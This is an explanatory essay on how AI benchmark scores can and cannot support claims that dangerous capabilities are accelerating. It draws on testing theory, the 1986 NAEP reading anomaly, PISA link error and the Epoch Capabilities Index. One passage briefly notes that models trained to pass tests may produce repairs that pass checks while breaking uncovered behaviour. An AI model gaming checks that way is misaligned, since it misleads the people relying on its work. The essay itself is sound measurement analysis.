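# Using AI Capability Benchmarks to Track Safety-Relevant Change Over Time

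## What a score must satisfy to support a claim about change

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers built most benchmarks to compare models. Every model gets the same coding problems, mathematics questions or security exercises, and its score is usually the percentage it solves. Governments, AI companies and forecasters now also plot these scores against the models' release dates and read the curve as evidence about danger, such as whether models are getting better at breaking into computers, helping someone make a biological weapon, or building their own successors. A repurposed benchmark is one used this way even though its makers designed it for another purpose. A trend claim is a statement that a measured quantity has changed over time, by a certain amount, or at a changing rate.

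*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses benchmark scores in an argument about loss of control. It cites SWE-bench, a test that gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report and asks for a code change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Anthropic presents this rise as part of a pattern of accelerating improvement, and argues that the pattern, if it continues, points towards AI that designs its own successors, which might raise the risk that humans lose control of it. Anthropic also says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and uses its internal data for that. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Wong and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents rising scores in coding, mathematics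 and expert-level science alongside their implications for biological and cyber risk.

### Validity belongs to a use

Educational testers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of how people interpret test scores and act on those interpretations, not of the test itself. Scores on the same questions can mean different things when different people take the test in different settings, so Messick thought validation should continue for as long as the scores are used.

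Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turned this into a procedure. Test users write down the argument that leads from the answers to the conclusion, including every inference and assumption, and then check whether each is plausible. Several of Kane's general points apply directly to repurposed benchmarks. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. Evidence for an interpretation of a score does not validate a use based on that interpretation, and the evidence needed changes when the use changes.

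*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same thinking to AI. It takes its definition of validity from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Its main example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is fairly safe to conclude that the system will also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the techniques overlap. The same score gives far less support to the conclusion that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because expert reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and a grasp of one's own thinking, and olympiad problems provide little evidence of these. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach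 to machine learning, describes the same trade-off, in which more general inferences must meet stronger conditions.

A rival account treats validity as a property of the measuring instrument and asks whether the instrument corresponds to something real. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the two accounts as compatible, with the rival account covering what exists and Kane's covering what one may infer. Kane's is more useful for trend claims because it allows a benchmark to be valid for one purpose but not another. For example, SWE-bench might rank coding models well but still be a poor measure of how close AI is to designing its successor. The distinction also matters legally. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and warn that the classification could become meaningless if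 the benchmarks do not capture the risk.

### Five inferences

Between a pair of benchmark scores and a statement that some danger is growing lie five inferences:

1. Scoring: the score reflects what the model actually did.
2. Comparability: scores from two dates mean the same thing.
3. Ability: the difference between the scores reflects a difference in ability.
4. Relevance: that ability bears on the safety question.
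5. Cause: the change has the cause that the claim gives it.

Scoring fails when the scorer checks too little. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) gives the example of a test that checks whether a script runs but not what state the script leaves the computer in. SWE-bench checks repairs with the project's own tests, so a repair that passes them but breaks something they don't cover counts as a success. If the share of false successes stayed constant, it would distort a trend very little. But a developer who trains models to pass tests may well raise that share from one model to the next, and part of the rise in the score would then reflect an increase in unnoticed failures.

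Scores stop being comparable when the test conditions change. These conditions include the harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and limits that surround the model. *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading*, a forum post, lists several differences that can be mistaken for progress: more computing power when answering, more attempts per question, access to tools, or a different team running the test. Companies also like to report their successes, so published scores may not be a fair sample of all scores.

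Testing theory has studied the inference from scores to ability more than any other. Messick named two ways a test can fail to capture its construct, the property its makers want to measure. The test can be too narrow and leave out part of the property, or something extraneous can affect the scores. He called one form of the second problem construct-irrelevant easiness, as when a pupil gets a falsely high score on a reading test because they already know the passage. The parallel in AI is contamination, in which benchmark questions or their answers leak into a model's training data. Deliberately training a model for a particular benchmark has a similar effect, even without a leak.

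The same forum post observes that designers have built some benchmarks to be hard for the leading models of the day, which makes later models look more improved than they are. Suppose models A and B each solve 100 questions from a pool of 200, including 70 that both solve. A designer who has access only to A removes every question A can solve and publishes the remaining 100. A scores 0% on this benchmark and B, released a few months later, scores 30%, even though the two models are equally capable.

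The relevance of the score is usually the largest assumption in a safety claim. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. A higher score on such a test may show only that models have become more capable. The opposite error is to treat an exam result as practical skill. A person who passes a hard biology exam can probably do some biology, because the two tend to go together in people. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) quotes the benchmark analyst Greg Burnham to the effect that nobody can rely on AI systems to show the same correlations as humans. Criterion evidence, which shows that scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test, would close this gap.

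The last requirement concerns cause, which commentators often leave unstated. A steepening curve is not enough to show that AI is now speeding up its own development, because larger budgets, more staff or a new training method would also steepen it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They attributed this to the spread of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps. Progress did accelerate on their measure, but their explanation does not require AI systems to have done research on AI.

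Good evidence for one of these inferences does not make up for missing evidence for another. Even with a flawless scorer and a constant harness, a benchmark may not be relevant to safety.

### Drift, merging and two kinds of baseline

Calibration drift is one of a few recurring problems that cause most of the trouble with comparability. It is a change in what a given score means that comes from the test, its scoring or its statistical fit rather than from the models. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each question on a benchmark. With one attempt per question, it scores about 40%. The organisers then change the rule to count a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, so the same model now scores about 87%. Real attempts are less independent, so the real increase would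 be smaller, but it would still come entirely from the scoring change.

Merging joins the results of several tests into one series, usually because the older test has saturated, meaning the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Putting two tests on a common scale is called linking, and it requires shared questions or test-takers. For example, if three models have taken both tests and averaged 80% on the old one and 30% on the new one, the analyst treats those two scores as the same level and continues the curve from there. If the three models happen to be unusually good at the kind of question the new test contains, the 30% is too high for a typical model of that level, and every later point on the merged curve is too low. The uncertainty this introduces is called link error, and testing more models on the new test alone does not reduce it.

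The word "baseline" has two meanings in this field. One is a human baseline, the human performance or working time against which an analyst expresses a model's result. In one Anthropic exercise, a model has to speed up a piece of training code, and the company estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. A fourfold speed-up therefore counts as four to eight hours of human work, depending on the researcher. If the company recruited faster researchers who needed only two hours, every fourfold speed-up would count as two hours, including those that models achieved long ago.

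A slope ratio is the recent rate of improvement divided by the rate in a baseline period, which is an earlier stretch of the same trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) examines a safety threshold that a model crosses if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The paper requires the trend to refer to a fixed time frame. A moving baseline can hide acceleration. Suppose progress is 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. Measured against the first year, the fourth year has a slope ratio of 8, which crosses the threshold. An analyst who always compares with the year before gets a ratio of 2 every year and never finds that the threshold has been crossed.

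### A formula for ability and difficulty

Percentages from different tests do not add up or line up by themselves, so analysts who want one scale often borrow from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The two-parameter version is

success = logistic(a(C − D))

The probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is the logistic function of a(C − D), where C is the test-taker's ability and D is the question's difficulty. The slope a sets how sharply the probability rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. The logistic function turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1 by the rule 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. With C = 1.5, D = 1 and a = 2, a(C − D) is 1, and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about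 73%.

In school testing, the formula gives the probability that a pupil answers one question correctly. Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to a model's average score on a whole benchmark, so *D* becomes the benchmark's difficulty and *a* depends on how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. They can then place models on one scale even if the models have not taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a rescaled version of their method.

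Raw percentages mislead about the speed of progress because the curve is not a straight line. Suppose D = 1 and a = 2 stay fixed while ability rises in equal steps from 1 to 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Success goes from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 15 and then 7, even though ability rises by the same amount each time.

The formula also doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding the same amount to C and D changes nothing, because only their difference matters. Multiplying both by ten and dividing a by ten also leaves the result unchanged, so C = 15, D = 10 and a = 0.2 give 73% again. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a commonsense reasoning test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They note that without such a fix, it is hard to compare statistical fits made on different amounts of data. An analyst who refits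 the scale every few months and fixes it differently will publish new numbers for old models, which is calibration drift with a purely statistical cause.

Within a single fit, the zero and unit of the scale can be chosen freely without changing the ratio of two slopes. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but if Tuesday's warming was twice Monday's in one, it was also twice Monday's in the other. A change that stretches one part of the scale more than another does not preserve the ratio.

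### Higher and faster

The claim that this year's models score higher than last year's requires only an ordered scale, on which more ability never gives a lower score. Claiming that progress has sped up means comparing an early gap with a late one, which makes sense only if the scale has equal units, so that a point stands for the same amount of ability at the bottom as at the top.

Four hypothetical models from four successive years have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table also gives the squares and square roots of those scores.

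| Year | Score | Squared | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |

All three columns rank the models identically. The original scores rise by 1 each year. The squares rise by 3, then 5, then 7, so progress is 2.3 times as fast in the last year as in the first. In the square roots, progress in the last year is about two-thirds as fast as in the first. Someone who knows only the order of the models has no reason to prefer one column to another, so they have no basis for saying whether progress is accelerating.

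The IRT formula does not fix a definite scale. Write A for e^C and B for e^D, and the formula becomes success = A^a/(A^a + B^a). This version predicts the same percentage for every model on every question, so test results cannot favour either version. Yet linear growth in C is exponential growth in A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same point with chess programs. Their progress has been linear in Elo, the rating system of competitive chess, but could as correctly be called exponential on another measure. The odds of winning are one such measure, since every 400 Elo points multiply them by ten. Ord asks whether AI that improves AI could cause explosive growth, and the answer depends partly on which quantity is supposed to grow explosively.

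*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that two defensible measures can support opposite conclusions about whether the gap between developers is growing. If one developer's computing budget grows exponentially away from a rival's, their benchmark percentages can still converge, because better hardware and methods raise even the poorer developer's score towards 100%. The last few points near that ceiling also take much more computing power to gain. On one widely used estimate of how training scales, halving a model's error rate takes about ninety times the computing power.

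Anthropic's SWE-bench figures rose from low single digits to near the maximum, which is very strong evidence that models became better at the benchmark's tasks. Anthropic introduces the figures as "the same pattern" as its evidence of acceleration, but they are too few to show that. Two scores taken two years apart give only an average speed, which is consistent with progress that sped up, held steady or slowed down. A percentage score also has to flatten near 100 in any case.

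### Whether benchmark scores have units

Lizka extends this point into a general criticism of benchmarks. The designers of a typical benchmark decide, partly by taste, which tasks to include and how much each one counts. Those decisions stretch some regions of the scale and compress others, so the bends, jumps and slopes people find when they plot the scores may reflect the mixture of tasks. Lizka calls this the Y-axis problem, and concludes that arithmetic on such scores means little unless they have natural units, meaning that they estimate a quantity that means something outside the test. Lizka disclaims any real background in benchmarking or statistics, but the argument doesn't require one because the four-number table is enough to support it.

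The essay's worked example is FrontierMath, a benchmark whose three original tiers contain 300 very hard mathematics problems. If a new model gains 20 percentage points on them, it has solved 60 more problems. Its mathematical ability may have grown a great deal, or the 60 problems may have been similar and all required one skill that was previously missing. The score would be the same in either case. Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. According to Lizka's figures from December 2025, one Gemini model solved roughly 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of an extra-hard fourth tier, while another solved 60% and 5%. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much the harder problems should count, which the scores don't determine.

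Lizka exempts several kinds of measure. Some count real quantities, such as an agent's profits, the time people save with AI help, or METR's time horizon, which expresses what a model can do in terms of human working time. Others have units specific to the activity, such as Elo in chess. Much of the criticism also doesn't apply to comparisons of lag. The claim that cheap models reach a given score nine months after expensive ones requires only the order of the scores and their dates, at least until all the models reach the ceiling. A benchmark without units can still show that a model has done something no earlier model could do, which is enough for some safety decisions.

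Even when a score has natural units, such as hours, whether progress is accelerating can depend on the choice of scale. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every six months, progress accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in the logarithm of hours.

A scale without units can also gain them if equal steps on it predict equal steps in something that has units. Ho and colleagues tested this for their merged capability scale using models for which METR had measured a time horizon. They used about 60% of these models to fit a straight line from capability score to the logarithm of the horizon, then checked the line against the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). A line based on one set of graduate-level science questions reached 0.75, and the median over the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. By their formula, an increase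 of about 0.19 anywhere on the capability scale goes with a doubling of the horizon, which is what having equal units would mean.

The translation into time horizons does address the Y-axis problem, but less securely than the 0.85 suggests. Newer models do better on nearly everything, so any two measures that rise with release date will correlate. A close fit is also easier to get with few models. FrontierMath alone gave an R² of 0.97, but on only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues themselves discount it. More seriously, a claim about acceleration depends on the relation being linear, which a high R² does not show. For example, a straight line fitted to the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the table predicts their squares with an R² of 0.97, even though the scores rise by 1 each time and the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 7. Ho and colleagues call the translation fairly speculative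 and say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means.

Lizka doubts that merging benchmarks helps at all. Benchmark makers tend to share habits and target the same models, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only as much evidence as three independent ones.

A scale's units apply to the outcome that the scale predicts. A capability score that tracks working time on software tasks arguably has equal units for software work. To measure how much more a model could help someone attack a power grid or grow a pathogen, the score would have to predict success at those tasks, or at safe stand-ins for them, and only data on such tasks can show whether it does.

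## The 1986 United States reading scores: a changed test and an implausible decline

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a United States government programme that tests national samples of schoolchildren. Its reading results go back to 1971 and cover pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. In the 1980s the Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran NAEP under contract to the Education Department. One of NAEP's purposes from early on was to measure change, and its 1986 round tested about 100,000 pupils across all subjects, but a few changes to the test booklets made its reading trend unreliable.

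When ETS compared the 1986 reading scores with those from 1984, the averages were substantially lower for 9- and 17-year-olds and slightly higher for 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, 1988). The drop was far larger than anything in NAEP's history, according to Mazzeo and von Davier's *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design* (2008).

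NAEP's officials did not believe the result. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, as saying that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". He had some evidence for this, since the 13-year-olds' reading scores and the scores in the other subjects looked normal. Officials also asked commercial test publishers and state testing offices about their own reading tests, which showed no similar decline. ETS held back the trend report and looked for an error.

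### The same questions in different booklets

ETS had reused reading passages and questions from 1984, so at first sight the two tests were the same. But the booklets around those questions had changed in several ways, which Mazzeo and von Davier list:

- In 1984 the questions came in fixed clusters. In 1986 ETS broke up the clusters, so a question could have different neighbours and a different position.
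- Booklets in 1984 paired reading with writing. In 1986 they paired it with mathematics and science and, for 17-year-olds, also with computer competence, history and literature.
- Pupils had one or two minutes longer for each cluster, but each cluster also contained more questions.
- The ink colour and the length of the printed lines changed. Pupils now filled in an oval to give their answer, where they had previously circled it.

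These changes matter, even though none of them looks like a change in what the test measures, because comparing two years on an IRT scale requires assuming that a repeated question has kept its difficulty. In the formula from the previous section, the chance of a correct answer depends on C − D, the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose a pupil has an ability of 1 and a question has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which gives a 73% chance of success. If the new booklet raises the question's difficulty to 0.2, the chance falls to 69%. An analyst who still believes the difficulty is 0 will conclude that the pupil's ability has fallen to 0.8. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data, because a pupil with an ability of 0.8 facing the old question would have the same chance of success.

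Testers call these changes context effects. Mazzeo and von Davier, drawing on their experience with NAEP, say testers can rarely predict them and can detect them afterwards only if someone has collected the right data.

### Why the existing data could not settle the matter

Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control in the 1986 assessment "beyond any reasonable doubt". Investigators also considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing and might have upset some pupils. The remaining explanation was the changes to the test booklets, but ETS could not estimate their effect from the data it had. Because the pupils and the test had both changed, comparing the two years' scores could not show how much of the decline came from each.

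The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most of them also blamed the test's design and administration. They pointed out that pupils took the test 22 days earlier in the school year than in 1984 and had to answer more questions about their background. The gap between strong and weak pupils had widened a great deal, which suggested that the changes had hurt weaker pupils most. The panel also suspected that the 1984 average was unusually high, because school reforms in 1983 might have caused more pupils to drop out, leaving fewer weak readers among the 17-year-olds tested.

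Jeanne Chall, a panel member who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and came from changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics (teaching children to sound out words). Edward Haertel, who chaired the panel, replied that curricula do not change that fast. His reply is plausible, but it relies on an expectation of what the result should have been. Haertel himself saw the problem with such arguments, and said that a test isn't doing much good if people look for other explanations whenever it produces a surprise.

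### The 1988 bridge study

ETS settled most of the question with a bridge study, which gives comparable groups the old and new versions of a test at the same time. Any difference between the groups' scores must then come from the test or from chance. In 1988 ETS drew two randomly equivalent samples of pupils at each age. One took the 1984 test under the 1984 procedures, and the other took the 1986 test under the 1986 procedures.

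Average scores on the two versions differed by 2 to 8 points on the NAEP scale, depending on age. The table gives these differences in standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around their average) alongside the original result.

| Age | Change from 1984 to 1986 as first analysed | Difference between the two versions in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Substantial fall | 0.05 |
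| 13 | Slight rise | 0.16 |
| 17 | Substantial fall | 0.22 |

A fifth of a standard deviation is a large difference for NAEP. Mazzeo and von Davier note that the differences caused by the new booklet design at ages 13 and 17 were larger than any change in reading that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) give the full account of the experiment in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, their report concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. So the changed test did not account for the whole decline. Zwick (1992) likewise says that the apparent drop resulted "in part" from changes in the order and context of the questions. The changed test explains the decline much better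 for the 17-year-olds than for the 9-year-olds, whose scores had also fallen steeply although the new version made little difference to them. The experiment also tested all the changes together, so it could not show whether the timing, the neighbouring subjects or the ovals had lowered the scores.

The trend for 13-year-olds looked normal, and officials had used it as evidence that the trends for 9- and 17-year-olds were wrong. But the change of test had a large effect on 13-year-olds too. Their slight rise became a slight decline once ETS allowed for the changed test, which suggests that the 1986 version had raised their scores enough to hide a real decline. If the other two trends had also looked normal, nobody would have run the experiment, and the error at age 13 would have stayed in the record.

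NAEP never published the 1986 reading scores as part of the trend. *Trends in Academic Progress*, published by NCES, the federal statistics centre responsible for NAEP, charts a 1986 score for mathematics, but its reading series goes straight from 1984 to 1988. Education Week (1990) reported that 17-year-olds improved over those four years and 9-year-olds stayed level. If the 1986 scores had been included, reading would have appeared to fall sharply and then make a remarkable recovery.

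### Keeping the measure the same

The 1990 report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive rounds. NAEP has since assumed that any change to the measure might matter unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

A test that follows this rule goes out of date as the curriculum changes and testing methods improve. Zwick describes this as one of NAEP's basic dilemmas, since the assessment has to measure change while keeping up with both.

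NAEP responded by running two assessments. NCES describes the main assessment as covering various subjects in grades 4, 8 and 12, with results for states as well as the nation. Its content can change as schooling changes. A separate long-term trend assessment covers only reading and mathematics, at ages 9, 13 and 17, and gives only national results. NAEP kept the reading passages and questions in the trend assessment essentially the same from 1984 to 2004, and reprinted the same booklets through the 1980s and 1990s.

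By 2004 even the trend assessment needed modernising. The old procedures made no special arrangements for pupils with disabilities or those still learning English, so many could not take part. This time NAEP planned the bridge study in advance. About 14,000 pupils took the old version in each subject, while 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new mathematics test. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Trends in Basic Reading Skills among School-Age Children* reports that average reading scores differed only because the new version included pupils whom the old one had left out. NCES could therefore continue the series, with a warning that the tested population had changed. The series still runs. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that 9-year-olds read better in 2025 than in 2022 or 1971.

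Running two assessments costs more than running one, and their results can disagree. But the arrangement accounts for the different requirements of describing present schooling and measuring change, which one set of questions may not meet.

### Link error in PISA

Most testing programmes replace some questions in each round and link the rounds through the ones they keep. For example, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares 15-year-olds across countries, had 141 questions in its first reading test in 2000. It kept 28 of them, about a fifth, for the 2003 and 2006 rounds, and every reading trend over those years depends on those 28 questions. By comparison, the main NAEP reading tests of 2005 and 2007 shared ten of their 13 question clusters.

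A different choice of 28 questions would have produced a somewhat different trend, because pupils do not improve equally on every question. PISA publishes an estimate of this source of error, called link error, for comparisons between rounds. In the simplest version of the calculation, the analyst measures how much easier or harder each shared question has become relative to the others, then divides the standard deviation of those shifts by the square root of the number of questions.

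Suppose the shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points on the PISA scale. With 28 questions, the link error is 20/√28, or about 3.8 points. Now suppose a country's average rises by 10 points between two rounds, and each average has a sampling error of 3 points because PISA tests only some of the country's pupils. Without link error, the uncertainty of the change is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. At the usual 95% level, a change must be about twice that, 8.3 points, to be statistically significant, so the 10-point rise is significant. With link error included, the uncertainty becomes √(3² + 3² + 3.8²), or 5.7 points. The threshold rises to 11.1 points, and the 10-point rise is no longer significant.

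Testing every 15-year-old in the country would remove the sampling error but would not reduce the 3.8 points. Only more shared questions, or better chosen ones, would do that. Even 28 questions may contain less information than the formula assumes, because reading questions come in groups attached to one passage. A pupil who knows the passage's topic, or stumbles over one word in it, may do better or worse on the whole group.

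Link error also excludes some problems that can arise between rounds. PISA distributes its booklets so that each should produce roughly the same average score. Mazzeo and von Davier found that in nearly every country the averages differed by far more than would be expected by chance. PISA corrects for this with a single international adjustment, but the effect varies between countries, so some of it may remain in each country's trend. Mazzeo and von Davier recommended more shared questions, booklets that changed less between rounds, and a bridge study if PISA changed its design.

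### Pupils and AI models

The lesson about context applies to AI almost unchanged, with the harness in place of the test booklet. If having to fill in an oval can affect a 9-year-old's score, the rules for extracting an answer from a model's output can affect the model's score too.

However, AI researchers lack one safeguard that NAEP had. The 1986 drop looked implausible because national reading averages had always moved slowly. AI scores move fast, and almost everyone expects them to rise, so a harness change that adds ten points to a new model's score will look like ordinary progress. Errors that fit the expected trend are the least likely to prompt an investigation, much like the error at age 13.

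AI researchers are better off in another respect. Taking one version of a test can affect how a pupil does on the other, and ETS could not bring back the 17-year-olds of 1984, so it needed large random samples to create two equivalent groups. Researchers can run a model on both versions without the first run affecting the second, and can repeat each run as often as they can afford. They can also give today's test to an old model if its developer has preserved the exact version. A bridge study for an AI benchmark could therefore be cheap by NAEP's standards.

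Such a study supports a narrower conclusion, though. NAEP tests a random sample of pupils, so an effect measured on them applies, within a known margin, to the nation's pupils of that age. The models tested on a benchmark are few, many are closely related, and they are not a sample of the models that developers will release next year. Even among pupils, the same new booklets had very different effects at ages 9 and 17. A harness change that lowers one model's score by three points may not affect its successor's, so researchers cannot safely measure a correction once and apply it to every later model.

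The maxim is less reliable when models may have trained on the questions. NAEP could reuse its booklets for two decades because new children turned 9 each year without having seen them. A public benchmark has no such supply of fresh test-takers, and once models have trained on its questions, those questions no longer measure the same thing. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a fixed test can still become too easy. NAEP's reading averages moved by a fraction of a standard deviation over decades, so the same questions remained informative, whereas SWE-bench came close to saturation within two years. Anyone who wants a longer AI trend has to join several tests together and accept the resulting link error.

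## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to show a trend across several generations of models. Epoch therefore joins dozens of benchmarks into one series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

A single benchmark also misses progress among models that score near the bottom or top of its scale. Ho and colleagues, whose method the index uses, note that two early OpenAI models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, so that test could not separate them either.

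Ho and colleagues built their method to measure the speed of AI progress, forecast it, estimate how quickly better methods reduce the computing power a model needs, and detect sudden accelerations, such as one that might follow if AI systems took over AI research. Tracking long-run change is therefore an intended use of the index, even though most of its benchmarks are repurposed. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors worked there. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is an independent product to which Epoch holds full rights. Google DeepMind's models appear in the ranking, so it helps that Epoch has made the code public.

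### Fitting a table that is four-fifths empty

The paper's data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth. Epoch produced some of these itself under consistent conditions. The rest came from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. The paper leaves out every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model does little to connect the benchmarks to one another.

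A computer then estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and uses the IRT formula to predict the 1,324 scores. It then adjusts the values to minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty against extreme values. A model that was never tested on FrontierMath still gets a place on the scale, because it shares other benchmarks with models that were.

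The fit doesn't use release dates or computing budgets, so nothing in it forces newer models to score higher. Even so, the best models' estimated ability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The paper fixed the zero and unit of the scale with WinoGrande. The index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average of these values and a 90% credible interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch sets their values by definition. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

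Early models have much wider intervals than recent ones. In an Epoch AI table with data to December 2025, GPT-5.1 scores 150.3, with an interval of 148.8 to 152.0. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8, with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7.

### How a few bad questions change a link

Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 1. The old test has a difficulty of 0, and the new test's difficulty is unknown. Model B scores 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. When the slope is 1, the IRT formula can be rearranged so that a model's ability minus a test's difficulty equals ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the model's score. B's score of 80% on the old test gives 1.386, so its ability is 1.386. Its score of 20% on the new test gives −1.386, so the new test's difficulty is 1.386 above B's ability, or about 2.77.

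Model A came out a year before B, took only the old test and scored 20%, which gives it an ability of −1.39. Model C came out a year after B, took only the new test and scored 80%, which gives it 4.16.

Now suppose that 5% of the old questions are unsolvable, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. The highest possible score is then 95%, so B has solved 80/95 of the solvable questions, or 84%. Its ability becomes 1.67, and the new test's difficulty becomes 3.06. A has solved 20/95, or 21%, and its ability changes only slightly, to −1.32.

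| | All old questions solvable | 5% of old questions unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of A | −1.39 | −1.32 |
| Ability of B | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Difficulty of the new test | 2.77 | 3.06 |
| Ability of C | 4.16 | 4.45 |
| Gap from A to B | 2.77 | 3.00 |
| Gap from B to C | 2.77 | 2.77 |

B moves more than A because the curve is flat near the top. The gap between the first two generations widens by 8%. C also moves up, even though it has no score on the faulty test, because its place on the scale depends on the link through B.

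The correction changes the result from steady progress to a slight slowdown in the second year. If the unsolvable questions had been in the new test instead, the second gap would have widened, and the same models would have shown a slight acceleration. Using a hundred models to make the link would average out each model's peculiarities but would not remove this error, which comes from the test.

Epoch AI corrects benchmark scores for known faults, but undiscovered faults still affect the index. *Included benchmarks* explains that Epoch rescales scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The largest such correction it mentions is for the first version of FrontierMath, which had an error rate of 43% in its three main tiers. Because the highest achievable score was therefore 57%, a score of 10% becomes 17.5% and a score of 40% becomes 70%. If the benchmark's slope is held fixed,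 this increases the estimated capability gap between two models with those scores by about a third.

### The acceleration of April 2024

To look for a change in the pace of progress, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the best models' abilities. The line fit best with the bend in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. They had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the ratio was at least 2, so this one narrowly missed the threshold. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7. In a later analysis of the index itself, Epoch AI found that the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024.

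Ho and colleagues also tested how well the method detects accelerations. They generated artificial histories, typically with 600 models and 30 benchmarks, in which the models' abilities grew steadily until the pace suddenly increased. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. When noise was moderate and the acceleration applied to every model, the method detected a doubling of pace within two or three months. Noise mattered most, and detection took about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest.

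The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of histories without an acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the method never misses a real acceleration, someone who thinks one is as likely as not should be 72% confident in it after an alarm, and someone who started at 10% should be only 23% confident. So Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

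The artificial histories were also easier test cases than the real one. Each artificial model had a single ability, as the method assumes, and models appeared evenly over time. In the real data, the baseline period contains few models and the scale measures them poorly. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best score rose by about 11 points, or 5 a year. If GPT-3.5's true score is at the bottom of its uncertainty interval, the rise was about 26 points, or 11 a year. Over the next 17 months, up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best score rose by 24 points, or 17 a year. Progress was faster in the second period either way, but the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.4. These figures use only the first and last model of each period. Epoch's ratio of 1.9 comes from fitted lines and falls within the same range, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger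 than the evidence for how much it did.

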